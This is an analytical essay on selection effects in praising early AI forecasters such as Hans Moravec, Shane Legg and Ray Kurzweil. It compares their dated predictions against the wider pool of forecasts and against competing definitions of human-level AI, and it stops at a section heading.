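# Selection effects in crediting forecasters whose AI predictions came true

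## What is claimed when an AI forecaster is said to have been right?

For more than sixty years, people have been predicting when machines will match human intelligence. Many of them named a year, often by extrapolating the growth of computing power. Now that AI has become very capable, a few of those years look about right, and the people who named them are being praised for their foresight. How much praise they deserve depends on what they said and why, and may also depend on how many other people made predictions that nobody now mentions. A *selection effect* is the distortion that results when cases come to public attention through a process related to the outcome, and praise given after the event is an obvious place to look for one.

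### The praise of 2026

Much of the recent praise has gone to Hans Moravec, a retired roboticist who worked for many years at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that machines would overtake the human brain in computing power in about forty years. A few years after his second book, *Robot* (1999), he largely withdrew from public life until 2026, when he let a journalist from *New York* magazine visit him at home.

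In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (Gwern, 2026) asked Moravec why he had stayed silent "despite your vindication", and called his 1988 projection of the price of computing "remarkably accurate". Gwern produced the list quickly with two AI models and credits them as co-authors, so the word "vindication" may not be Gwern's own choice. The sentiment is common, though. 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a retelling of the interview with Moravec on the Chinese business site Huxiu, has a title that means roughly that he was the first to predict AI's development correctly, forty years ago. Handley (2026), in *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial*, tells much the same story in Spanish.

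In Handley's version, Moravec thinks AI is moving even faster than expected. In the Chinese version, he thinks it is broadly on track and declines any credit for foresight, saying that sometimes one is just lucky.

The researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel raises an objection that does not depend on Moravec's modesty. He admires both Moravec and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and thinks they gave fairly precise dates decades ahead for roughly the right reasons. But he points out that for each of them there were dozens of forecasters who turned out to be wrong. He concludes that anyone who came across Moravec's or Legg's forecasts at the time should have given them only a little credence.

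Oldenziel's objection is milder than it may look. He grants that the two men understood something, but doubts that an outsider could have picked them out from the crowd before the event. Calling this "vindication" conflates the two issues, since a forecaster can have had real insight even though nobody else had good reason to believe it.

### How a hardware-based forecast works

Moravec's prediction was a *hardware-based forecast*, meaning he derived its date from the growth of computing power and an estimate of how much the predicted AI would need.

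Moravec first estimated how much computing the human brain does. He had been trying to make robots see, so he started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. According to 虎嗅网, he worked out how many neurons a retina has and how many operations it performs each second, then scaled the result up to the size of the rest of the brain. He arrived at about ten trillion operations per second.

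Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of microchips grows at a steady exponential rate, covers only the period since commercial silicon chips appeared in the 1960s. Moravec spent months in libraries extending the trend in the price of computing further back. He estimated how much calculation a dollar had bought over the previous century, from clerks with pencil and paper through the mechanical calculators of 1920 to the vacuum-tube computers of the 1940s.

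The last step is to read off a year. Moravec drew his estimates on a logarithmic chart, on which every tenfold increase takes up the same height, so that steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The brain's capacity is a horizontal line, since brains are not improving, and the forecast is the year in which the rising line crosses it. The same thing can be put as a formula:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(computing needed ÷ computing available now)

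John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's doctoral supervisor, believed that a mainframe of the 1960s was already fast enough for human-level intelligence if researchers could find the right program. Such a machine executed about a million instructions per second, ten million times less than Moravec thought necessary. A factor of ten million is a little over 23 doublings. If computing power at a given price doubles every eighteen months, a machine at the same price would reach Moravec's figure in about 35 years. If it doubles every two years, that would take about 47.

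An estimate of the brain's computing power that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the formula's predicted date by only five to seven years, and one that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves it by fifteen to twenty. This makes it easier to predict roughly the right year, so doing so is weak evidence that the forecaster estimated the brain's computing power correctly.

The chart shows when hardware crosses the line. A prediction of *human-level AI*, meaning AI that can do roughly the intellectual work people can do, also assumes that enough computing power will be turned into intelligence fairly soon after it becomes cheap. Moravec and McCarthy disagreed about this assumption. Moravec accepted it because he thought the field lacked computers, while McCarthy thought it lacked ideas. A person could accept every number in Moravec's chart and still side with McCarthy.

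### What counts as a hit

A forecaster may name a single year or give a *probability distribution* over many years, for instance 10 per cent by 2020, 50 per cent by 2030 and 90 per cent by 2060. The distribution carries much more information. Suppose that two people both name 2030, but one is nearly certain that human-level AI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, while the other regards 2030 as the median of a range from 2015 to the end of the century. If it arrives in 2029, the first deserves far more credit, having taken a far greater risk of being wrong, but nobody could tell the two forecasts apart from the year alone. It is also not always clear whether the year named is the most likely one, the one by which the forecaster thinks the chance is one half, or just the one in which the hardware becomes affordable.

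Forecasts that name a single year are rarely exactly right, so someone has to decide how many years of error to allow. That number is the *window*, and a forecast whose error falls within it is a *hit*. A two-year window and a fifteen-year window will produce quite different lists of successful forecasters. Anyone who chooses the window after seeing the outcome can widen it until a favourite forecaster has a hit.

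Moravec's admirers disagree about which of his predictions came true. Handley says he predicted that computers would match the brain's processing around 2028, while Gwern's list includes both a price for computing in the 2030s and human-level AI by roughly 2040. One of these predictions could come true while another fails.

The event itself is also not quite settled. Superhuman AI, human-level AI and brain-equivalent hardware are three different thresholds, and a forecast can only be a hit for a threshold that somebody has specified. As of late 2026, AI systems write, program and reason well and are automating a growing part of AI research, while robots remain much less capable. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design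 ever better AI systems, to start in 2027. The economist John Quiggin (2026) disagrees in *The Singularity has been postponed*, likening superhuman AI to fusion power and putting it twenty years off. That comparison fits badly with how fast AI systems are now automating AI research.

### Evidence, luck and the mailing list

When a forecast is a hit by some reasonable standard, people usually judge what it shows by comparing two explanations. The forecast may have come from a *skilled forecaster*, whose chance of a hit was well above average because of something they understood. Or it may have come from someone who had only the *chance rate*, which is the probability of a hit without special insight. The chance rate is never zero, and it rises as the window widens.

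The *likelihood ratio* compares the two explanations by dividing the probability of the evidence if the forecaster is skilled by its probability if the forecaster is not. A ratio far above one favours skill, and a ratio close to one means that the hit makes little difference either way. The conclusion also depends on the *prior*, which is the probability one gives to a claim before taking in the evidence. The probability afterwards is the *posterior*. For example, according to 虎嗅网, Gwern went from a low prior to a high posterior, at first thinking that arguments like Moravec's had a whiff of numerology about them and later concluding that Moravec had been right all along.

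All of this is straightforward if we know how the case came to our attention. An old swindle shows what can go wrong when we do not. A man writes to 1,024 people about a share, telling half of them that it will rise in the coming week and the other half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 who received the correct tip, and again tells half that the share will rise and half that it will fall. He repeats this each week, and after ten weeks one person has received ten correct tips in a row.

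That one person has now received ten correct tips in a row. The man who sent them knows nothing about shares, but somebody on his list was certain to receive ten correct tips. If he now offers her an eleventh for a large fee, it is no more likely to be right than a coin toss. She may trust him because she has correctly calculated that a man tossing a coin would get ten right in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. But she is wrong to treat the letters as a test of the man, because they were only the correct ones from a much larger mailing. The whole set of forecasts from which the remembered ones come is the *pool*, which she could not see.

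AI forecasters differ from the swindler in ways that favour the forecasters. Moravec believed his forecast and explained in a book how he had reached it, whereas the swindler has no reasons to give. Moravec also had no run of ten successes, since human-level AI arrives only once.

Selection still occurs, but at the end of the process. Handley writes that the boom in generative AI since late 2022 revived interest in the people who had anticipated it, and that many tried to track Moravec down. They looked for him because of how things had turned out. Had AI stalled in 2015, a magazine would probably not have sent someone to Pennsylvania to ask Moravec, a retired roboticist, about a chart from 1988.

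Selection can also occur within one author's work. In 1964 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote a paper on what he called the "ultraintelligent machine". jefftk had only ever seen people cite the paragraph describing the intelligence explosion, and that paragraph reads very well in 2026. Good declared in the paper's first sentence that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but people quote that sentence much less often. It now reads very differently to jefftk, who thinks the present rush to build one could get everybody killed.

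### Crediting a person, a method or a claim

To say that Moravec "was right" may be to give credit to any of three things, and a hit does not support them equally.

The claim may be that Moravec himself has good judgment, and that his views on other questions therefore deserve attention too. This is the most ambitious reading, and it has the largest practical consequences because he has views on a great many things. He now believes, for example, that human beings will have to make way for AI whatever they do. On this reading, his other forecasts matter as much as the famous one. In Robot Books.com's *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the interviewer asked whether human-level robots would turn out like fusion power, which always seems to be thirty years away. Moravec replied that fusion now seemed only ten years away. He may have been partly joking, but there was no fusion power station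 by the end of 2008, and this has not hurt his reputation.

Alternatively, one may be crediting the method. If extrapolating hardware is a good way to date the arrival of AI, then everybody who used it deserves some credit, including Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist whose exponential charts drew heavily on Moravec's. They also share the blame for any dates the method got wrong. The method may also have measured the wrong thing. Gwern's page includes a second list of questions, written by the AI model GPT-5.5 Pro, and one of them is based on the point that Moravec priced the computing needed to *run* a mind. Modern developers often use enormous amounts of computing for *training* a system so that it is cheap to run afterwards. If training is what mattered, then a chart of the price of running a brain may have given a good date partly by coincidence. The list also includes the question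 of which part of Moravec's forecast was "accidentally right".

The narrowest reading credits a forecaster with one particular claim. The best candidate is Moravec's view that intelligence needs a vast amount of computing, and that no elegant algorithm would let a small machine do without it. This view has held up very well, and it doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives. Moravec could be right about the computing even if human-level AI didn't arrive until 2060, and someone could name the exact year while being wrong about the computing.

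Other claims in the same forecast have been less accurate. Moravec expected advanced AI to consist of modules that engineers would write for particular abilities, with permitted and forbidden behaviour built in. ChatGPT instead runs on a neural network, a web of simulated connections that acquires its abilities from data with little human guidance. Geoffrey Hinton was developing the modern form of such networks in the 1980s, down the corridor from Moravec at Carnegie Mellon, but Moravec did not take them seriously. He thought that they copied the look of a brain without any understanding of how it worked, and he has admitted to a *New York* journalist that their success surprised him.

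Moravec came to expect a gentle succession, with people as ageing parents and machines as their children, when he believed that programmers would settle every detail of a machine's motives. Neural networks do not allow that sort of control, and he now expects attempts to restrain them to work poorly. Readers who trust him about the future because he was right about computing power are therefore relying on a forecast when he has given up one of its main assumptions.

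## What did the credited forecasters actually predict?

Moravec, Legg and Kurzweil get most of the praise for early AI forecasts. All three put dates in writing long before the current boom. Legg and Kurzweil have each kept roughly the same date for more than fifteen years. Moravec changed his repeatedly, and some of his dates are for computer hardware while others are for machine intelligence, so anyone who credits him has to decide which forecast to check.

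### Moravec's forecasts of the 1970s

Moravec began forecasting as a graduate student at Stanford. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he compared the brain with the PDP-10, then a standard computer in AI research. The PDP-10 took about 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as a filter, to an image of a million points. He estimated that the human visual system carries out 10,000 such operations per second, making it 1.6 million times as fast as the PDP-10. When he instead based the comparison on the number of neurons in the brain and how often they can switch, he again got a ratio of about a million.

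Electronics prices had been falling tenfold every five years, and he expected them to fall a thousandfold over the next ten because microprocessors were opening up a mass market. A machine a little weaker than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000 in 1976. On this projection, by 1986 a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million such machines, "putting human equivalence within reach".

McCarthy objected within weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times as powerful, which was a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary.

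The price forecast also failed. Moravec had expected roughly a PDP-10's worth of computing to cost a dollar by 1986, but in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he put its 1990 price at $1,000. The comparison is a little unfair, since his 1976 figure was for bare components bought in bulk and his 1990 figure was for a complete personal computer, but that can't account for a factor of a thousand.

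Moravec published more dated forecasts in 1978. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written for the science fiction magazine *Analog*, he said human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade". In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, he expected a $10 million computer with the power of a brain by the end of the century, and human-equivalent machines costing a year's salary within twenty years.

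In the second of these pieces, Moravec also gives a date for intelligence itself, based on an analogy with evolution. Evolution took roughly 300 million years to get from the first neuron to the worm, about 300 million more to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach humans. Moravec thought technology was repeating these steps at thirty-year intervals, with electronic switches by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980. The next step would therefore bring "truly smart machines by 2010". This argument doesn't use the price of computing, so it isn't a hardware-based forecast.

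In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), a short history of his own forecasts, Moravec explained that his ten-year forecast had assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he could see that nobody would fund one. He then allowed about twenty years for a supercomputer with enough power, provided AI received as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. These conditions partly excuse his early dates, but they also make those dates hard to test.

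### The dispute over *Mind Children*

By 1988, Moravec had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power from one trillion operations per second to ten trillion. In *Mind Children*, he predicted when hardware would reach that level. He wrote that, if the trend continued, this much power would be available "in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010", and he expected it "in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030".

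He also gave dates that sound like forecasts of intelligence. The relevant part of the book is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. Elsewhere he described a robot that would work beside people "in half a century", or about 2038, reasoning far better than humans and seeing and moving roughly as well as they do.

Readers disagree about what date these passages predict. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote an imaginary conversation in which Moravec predicts "strong AI" for about 2010. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for human-level AI.) Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI, thinks Moravec plainly said 2028 and was right. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, called Yudkowsky's reading uncharitable and took Moravec's book to mean something like 2010 to 2030, with wide margins of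 error. Carl Shulman, another researcher, also objected to Yudkowsky's reading. Gwern's list of questions gives Moravec's famous prediction as roughly 2040.

There is good evidence that Moravec didn't draw Yudkowsky's conclusion that AI should arrive with the first sufficiently powerful machine, which Moravec expected before 2010. Yudkowsky's reading has some logic, since the conclusion follows if computing power is the only thing missing. But in his 2004 history, Moravec recalled that by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI had come to seem unlikely to him, so he turned to the price of small computers. In 1998, he argued that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to create one artificial human when millions of real ones were available cheaply, so AI researchers would have to wait until the power became affordable.

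Moravec defended this view in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson. In *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, Hanson (1998) asked whether computing power set the pace of AI progress, since if it did, one could speed up progress by firing most AI researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. Moravec replied with a simple model in which the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations have enough power for human-level AI in year 20. If the same budget pays for only ten researchers with a supercomputer each, they have enough power in year 14. Moravec doubted that those ten could finish the job by then, because AI also needed a lot of trial and error by many people.

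Moravec did not expect intelligence to appear as soon as one very expensive machine could match the brain, so 2010 is not a fair reading of his position in 1998, and probably not in 1988 either. He clearly gave 2010 as a date for smart machines only in 1978, in a forecast based on evolution.

The case for 2028 is stronger, though Moravec described his forecast inconsistently. In the preface to his second book, posted online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he said that *Mind Children* had "rescheduled" humanlike performance for $10,000 personal computers in forty years. In 2004, he described the same forecast as ten trillion operations per second in a $10,000 computer by "about 2020 or 2030". The 1998 version describes what the machine can do, while the 2004 version gives only its speed. Both give a price ten times the $1,000 in the best-known sentence of *Mind Children*. It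 is not surprising that readers disagree about the forecast when Moravec's own summaries differ this much.

The hardware dates are easier to check. In a footnote to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky says Moravec "just about nailed" the supercomputer date, and puts the actual year at 2008. The actual year may have been even earlier. Moravec's history mentions a machine Virginia Tech built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. In 2004 it ran at more than ten trillion operations per second, well within his budget and before his predicted date.

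The $1,000 computer also came early. Sony's PlayStation 5, which went on sale for $500 in 2020, can do about ten trillion arithmetic operations per second. Most of that power is in a graphics processor, which is less flexible than the computers Moravec had in mind but runs neural networks very well. Human-level AI still did not exist when the console went on sale. Gwern admires the accuracy of the hardware forecast, but its date was about ten years too late, which is a factor of about a hundred at one doubling every eighteen months.

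### Moravec's later dates

Moravec moved back his predicted date for machine intelligence during the 1990s. According to the headline of a 1995 *Wired* interview, recorded in Elon University's archive of early predictions, he expected robots to become as smart as people by 2040.

In 1998, he raised his estimate of the brain's power again, to a hundred trillion instructions per second. He still put the retina at a billion instructions per second, but he now multiplied by 100,000, the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's, instead of scaling by the number of neurons. He thought the chess computer Deep Blue supported the new estimate. He estimated that it had about a thirtieth of a brain's power when it beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his own brainpower to chess.

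The higher estimate barely changed his date for the hardware, since computers had been improving faster than he expected. He now forecast that home computers would match the brain before 2030. That forecast looks very good. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5090, a graphics card that does about a hundred trillion operations per second. Its list price was $2,000, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, though that doesn't include the rest of the computer.

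But in the same article Moravec gave a much later date for intelligence. He compared human abilities to a landscape that slowly floods as computers improve. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks "within another half century", or by about 2048.

Moravec gave other dates at about the same time. In the preface, he projected humanlike competence in $1,000 computers in forty years, or 2038. He had also said forty years in 1988, so his predicted date had slipped by ten years. The preface also includes a timetable, with home vacuuming robots by 2005, general-purpose robots by 2010, and three further generations at ten-year intervals, ending with humanlike reasoning in about 2040. He suspected that his schedule was "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long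 run". In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article for *Scientific American*, he wrote that robot brains would "start rivaling human intelligence" by 2050.

So by the end of the decade he thought human-level AI would come about ten to twenty years after cheap brain-equivalent hardware. He had already abandoned the 2028 date that people now praise him for, in favour of later ones.

### Legg's distribution

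Legg's forecast is much easier to interpret because he gave a probability distribution. In a blog post at the end of 2009, he wrote that for the past ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025, and that he had now tried to be more precise. His most likely year was still about 2025, but his expected value, the probability-weighted average, was 2028. He gave a 90 per cent chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

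Legg's average of 2028 is later than his most likely year, 2025, because AI could arrive much later than that but not much earlier. He kept the same numbers at the end of 2011, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war intervened, and specified a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail towards later years. With those numbers, the distribution's midpoint is about 2027, so Legg thought there was an even chance that human-level AI would arrive by then.

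Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil, so the two men's dates are not independent. He was persuaded that computing power and the amount of data would both keep growing exponentially for decades, and that by the 2020s it would therefore be possible to train a system on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

Legg restated his forecast in December 2025 and defined his terms more carefully. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. He gave minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three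 to six years later.

This looks almost the same as his 2009 forecast, but whether it is depends on what he meant then by "roughly human-level". If he meant something like minimal AGI, his forecast has barely changed in sixteen years. If he meant something closer to full AGI, he now expects it in the early 2030s, several years later than he first thought, and comparing the 2009 forecast with his current one for minimal AGI obscures that delay.

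### Kurzweil's fixed date

In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070, a range too wide to be very informative. In the test, a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil narrowed his forecast for when a computer would pass the Turing test to 2029. He also predicted that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would match the human brain, which he estimated at 20 quadrillion calculations per second. He expected reports in 2019 of computers passing the Turing test, but thought knowledgeable people would not accept those tests as valid. His 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* moved the date for the $1,000 computer to 2023.

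*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) kept 2029 as the date for a machine to pass the Turing test and added 2045 for the "singularity", when Kurzweil expects machine intelligence to transform human life beyond recognition. In this book he estimated that imitating the brain's functions would take only ten thousand trillion calculations per second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020. Quiggin, who reviewed the book when it came out, considered Moore's law the key to the whole argument.

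In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, with $20,000 at stake, that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Unlike Legg, he gave no numerical probability, but the bet shows some confidence, and the two men had to write down what would count as passing.

Kurzweil's hardware forecasts have already failed. The $2,000 card from 2025 is about two hundred times too slow for his 1999 estimate and about a hundred times too slow for his 2005 one. It is much faster at the lower-precision arithmetic that AI systems use, but still not fast enough. His date for human-level AI may prove accurate anyway, because the hardware and the AI can arrive at different times. The hardware Moravec predicted came early, without human-level AI.

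### Picking one date out of many

The table compares the dated claims. "Not yet due" means the claim's date has not passed, even if some people think the event has already happened.

| Forecast | What was to happen | Date | As of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Brain-equivalent hardware for $1 million | 1986 | Wrong by about a thousandfold in price |
| Moravec, 1978 | Human equivalence, given a crash programme | 1980s | Did not happen; nor did the programme |
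| Moravec, 1978 | Human-equivalent machine for a year's salary | 1998 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1978 | Brain-equivalent computer for $10 million | By 2000 | About right, on an estimate of the brain he later raised a hundredfold |
| Moravec, late 1970s | Human competence in a supercomputer | About 2000 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1978 | "Truly smart machines" | 2010 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988 | Ten trillion operations per second for $10 million | Before 2010 | Right, by 2004 |
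| Moravec, 1988 | Ten trillion operations per second for $1,000 | By 2030 | Right, about ten years early |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human equivalence | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Moravec, 1988 | Robots that out-reason people and move as well | About 2038 | Not yet due |
| Moravec, 1995 | Robots as smart as people | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Moravec, 1998 | General-purpose robots | 2010 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1998 | A hundred trillion instructions per second in home computers | Before 2030 | About right, in 2025 |
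| Moravec, 1998 | Humanlike competence for $1,000 | 2038 | Not yet due |
| Moravec, 1998 | Fourth-generation robots with humanlike reasoning | About 2040 | Not yet due |
| Moravec, 1998 | Machines match even the peaks of human ability | About 2048 | Not yet due |
| Moravec, 1999 | Robot brains start to rival human intelligence | 2050 | Not yet due |
| Legg, 2009 and 2011 | Roughly human-level AGI | Most likely 2025, average 2028 | Most likely year has passed; most of the range is still open |
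| Legg, 2025 | Minimal AGI, 50 per cent | By 2028 | Not yet due |
| Legg, 2025 | Full AGI | Three to six years later | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | Turing test | 2020 to 2070 | Range has only just opened |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Brain-equivalent hardware for $1,000 | 2019 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | The same | 2023 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The same, on a lower estimate of the brain | About 2020 | Wrong |
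| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Not yet due |

The forecasts that have come due are mostly about hardware, and the results are mixed. Every forecast of intelligence that the three made with a firm date before today has failed. Legg's most likely year for human-level AI was 2025, but at the end of that year he said even minimal AGI was still about two years away.

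Moravec forecast human-level AI for 2028, 2038, 2040, 2048 and 2050, which would give his admirers a good chance of finding a date that worked. If a forecast counts as a hit when it falls within five years of the event, he would have a hit if human-level AI arrived in any year from 2023 to 2055. That range is 33 years, while a single date would cover only eleven. A reader who picks the closest date after the event can therefore, without any dishonesty, credit Moravec for three times as many possible arrival years.

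This is a selection effect within one author's work, and it can hurt him as well as help him. Moravec looks foolish if judged by the 2010 date that Yudkowsky chose, and prophetic if judged by Cannell's choice of 2028. It would be fairer to choose a rule before checking which date looks right, such as always taking a forecaster's latest considered date, since it reflects what he had learned. By that rule, Moravec's forecast is somewhere between 2038 and 2050, and he will have been too pessimistic by at least a decade if human-level AI arrives by 2028. Being his best-known forecast is a weak reason to prefer *Mind Children*, because its fame in 2026 owes a good deal to 2028 now looking about right.

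Legg and Kurzweil give readers much less choice of forecasts. Legg's 2025 and 2028 dates come from the same distribution and are only three years apart. Kurzweil has said 2029 since 1999, and he last gave a different forecast for the Turing test in 1990.

### Has human-level AI arrived?

Kurzweil's date of 2029, Legg's of 2028 and the 2028 date from *Mind Children* are all still in the future. Calling these predictions correct today assumes either that human-level AI will arrive close to those dates or that it is already here, and whether it is already here depends heavily on how it is defined.

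On a loose definition, AI has already passed the Turing test. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in 2025, people had five-minute text conversations with a human and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the same time, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. If this counts as passing, it happened about four years before Kurzweil's date. 虎嗅网 reports that Moravec had not expected neural networks to be able to pass the test so quickly.

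Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is much stricter. Each of three judges interviews every candidate for two hours, and the machine has to convince at least two of them that it is human, among other conditions. An AI system that can keep up a casual chat for five minutes may still fail when an expert has two hours to look for mistakes.

Legg's test is harder still. An AI system would have to pass a large set of typical human cognitive tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its inner workings would spend months searching for something ordinary it could not do. The Decoder reports that Legg would consider minimal AGI achieved only if they found nothing. Today's AI systems are much better at some things than others, so a test of their weakest abilities gives a later date for AGI than a test of their average performance.

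Moravec's 1998 standard included movement and hand-eye coordination as well as social interaction, and he expected machines to deal with any subject as intelligently as any human. AI systems have progressed much faster in social interaction than in the physical skills. In 2026 he told his interviewer that reaching the standard would not take long, so he too seems to think it has not yet been met.

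The choice of definition can even reverse the forecasters' ranking by accuracy. The next table gives the error in years for some of their dates, for three assumed dates of the event. The first is 2025, the year of the published five-minute test. The second is 2032, about the middle of Legg's present range for full AGI. The third is 2046, an arbitrary date twenty years away that represents a much stricter definition than any of the three forecasters used for these dates.

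| If the event comes in | Legg's 2025 | Moravec's and Legg's 2028 | Kurzweil's 2029 | Moravec's 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 25 |
| 2032 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 18 |
| 2046 | 21 | 18 | 17 | 4 |

With a three-year window, Legg's forecast and Moravec's 1988 forecast are hits under the loose definition, and Kurzweil's is a miss. Under the stricter definition, Kurzweil's is a hit and the others are misses. If no system qualifies until 2046, the best forecast in the table is Moravec's 2050, which few people now praise.

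The present AI boom makes the loose and middle definitions much more relevant than the last one. Still, people who disagree about the definition can keep disagreeing after every date in the table has passed. When Legg gave his forecast in 2009, he also predicted that when human-level AI arrived, sceptics would deny it.

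## How many others made such forecasts, and which are remembered?

Oldenziel objected that for each forecaster who now looks right, dozens turned out to be wrong. Nobody has a complete list of forecasts to check his claim against. The best substitute dates from 2012, which helps because its compilers could not have known which forecasts would look good in 2026.

### The MIRI dataset

The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. (The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.) Wang and Potter found 257 predictions made since 1950. Many gave no date and made another kind of claim, such as that AI was impossible. Of these 257, Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, counted 95 that gave some idea of when human-level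 AI would arrive.

These 95 forecasts came in many forms, so in *AI timeline prediction data* Armstrong reduced each to a single date. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance. These dates have a median of 2030 and a mean of 2040. The mean is later because a few forecasts are for the distant future. One is Armstrong's own from 2007, which put AI in 2207. He left it in the data, though he no longer stood by it.

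AI Impacts, a research project that studies AI forecasts, later edited the collection. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, researchers removed survey results, duplicates, forecasts that were not really about general AI, and repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, and added some forecasts that Wang and Potter had missed. This left 65 forecasts, and by Armstrong's method the median was still 2030.

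AI Impacts also read the statements in another way. For each forecaster, it looked for the earliest year by which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist, and the latest year for which it implies the opposite. Someone who says "about 2045" gets 2045 for both, while someone who says that AI will not be here by 2080 gets only the second. The median of the first set of years is 2037, and the median of the second is 2033. Both are a little later than Armstrong's median, but all three are within seven years of one another, so the median depends little on who reads the statements.

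The bigger problem is whose forecasts got into the collection. Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the Open Philanthropy Project, consulted many of the original texts for *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016). He found that 46 of the 65 forecasts came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser also found several forecasts missing from the collection, and suspects that compilers with different friends would have found a fairly different set.

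People who had no exciting date to announce are mostly forgotten. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists. According to Muehlhauser, 27 per cent expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years, or after 2022. The last group has done much better than the famous optimists of the period, but a survey doesn't link forecasts to names that people can remember.

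AI Impacts compared later surveys with public statements by similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the statements, and the typical difference was around a decade. In a 2006 poll recorded in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, 82 per cent of respondents said AI was more than fifty years away or would never come. A pool of public statements therefore leans early. Its centre is already close to 2030, so adding the people who kept quiet would probably reduce the share of forecasts near that year.

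### What share of the pool falls near 2029?

People now praise Moravec, Legg and Kurzweil for the dates they gave, 2028 and 2029. A forecast counts as a hit here if it names a year from 2026 to 2032, within three years of 2029. The share of forecasts in the pool that are hits would be a fair estimate of the chance rate if nobody had special insight, but an overestimate if some hits came from real understanding.

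*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives a standard deviation of 26 years for the forecast dates, excluding those after 2100. If the dates roughly follow a bell curve centred on 2030, about 1.5 per cent of them fall in each year near the centre, and about 11 per cent fall in the seven-year window. Moving the centre to 2037 lowers the window's share only to about 10 per cent. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because forecasters like round numbers and 2030 is inside the window.

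At 11 per cent there would be about eight misses for every hit, so Oldenziel's "dozens" looks too high for the written record, though he may also have meant forecasts that nobody wrote down. "Dozens" is even further off for the years in which Moravec wrote *Mind Children*. The compilers found only three forecasts published by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power.

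The search missed some forecasts from those years. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, another founder of the field, estimated that a general theory of intelligence was one to fifty years away, and that a machine close to human level in some technical professions would follow ten or fifteen years later. A range that wide could hardly be wrong, which may be why his forecast is not among the three.

### The hardware-based forecasts

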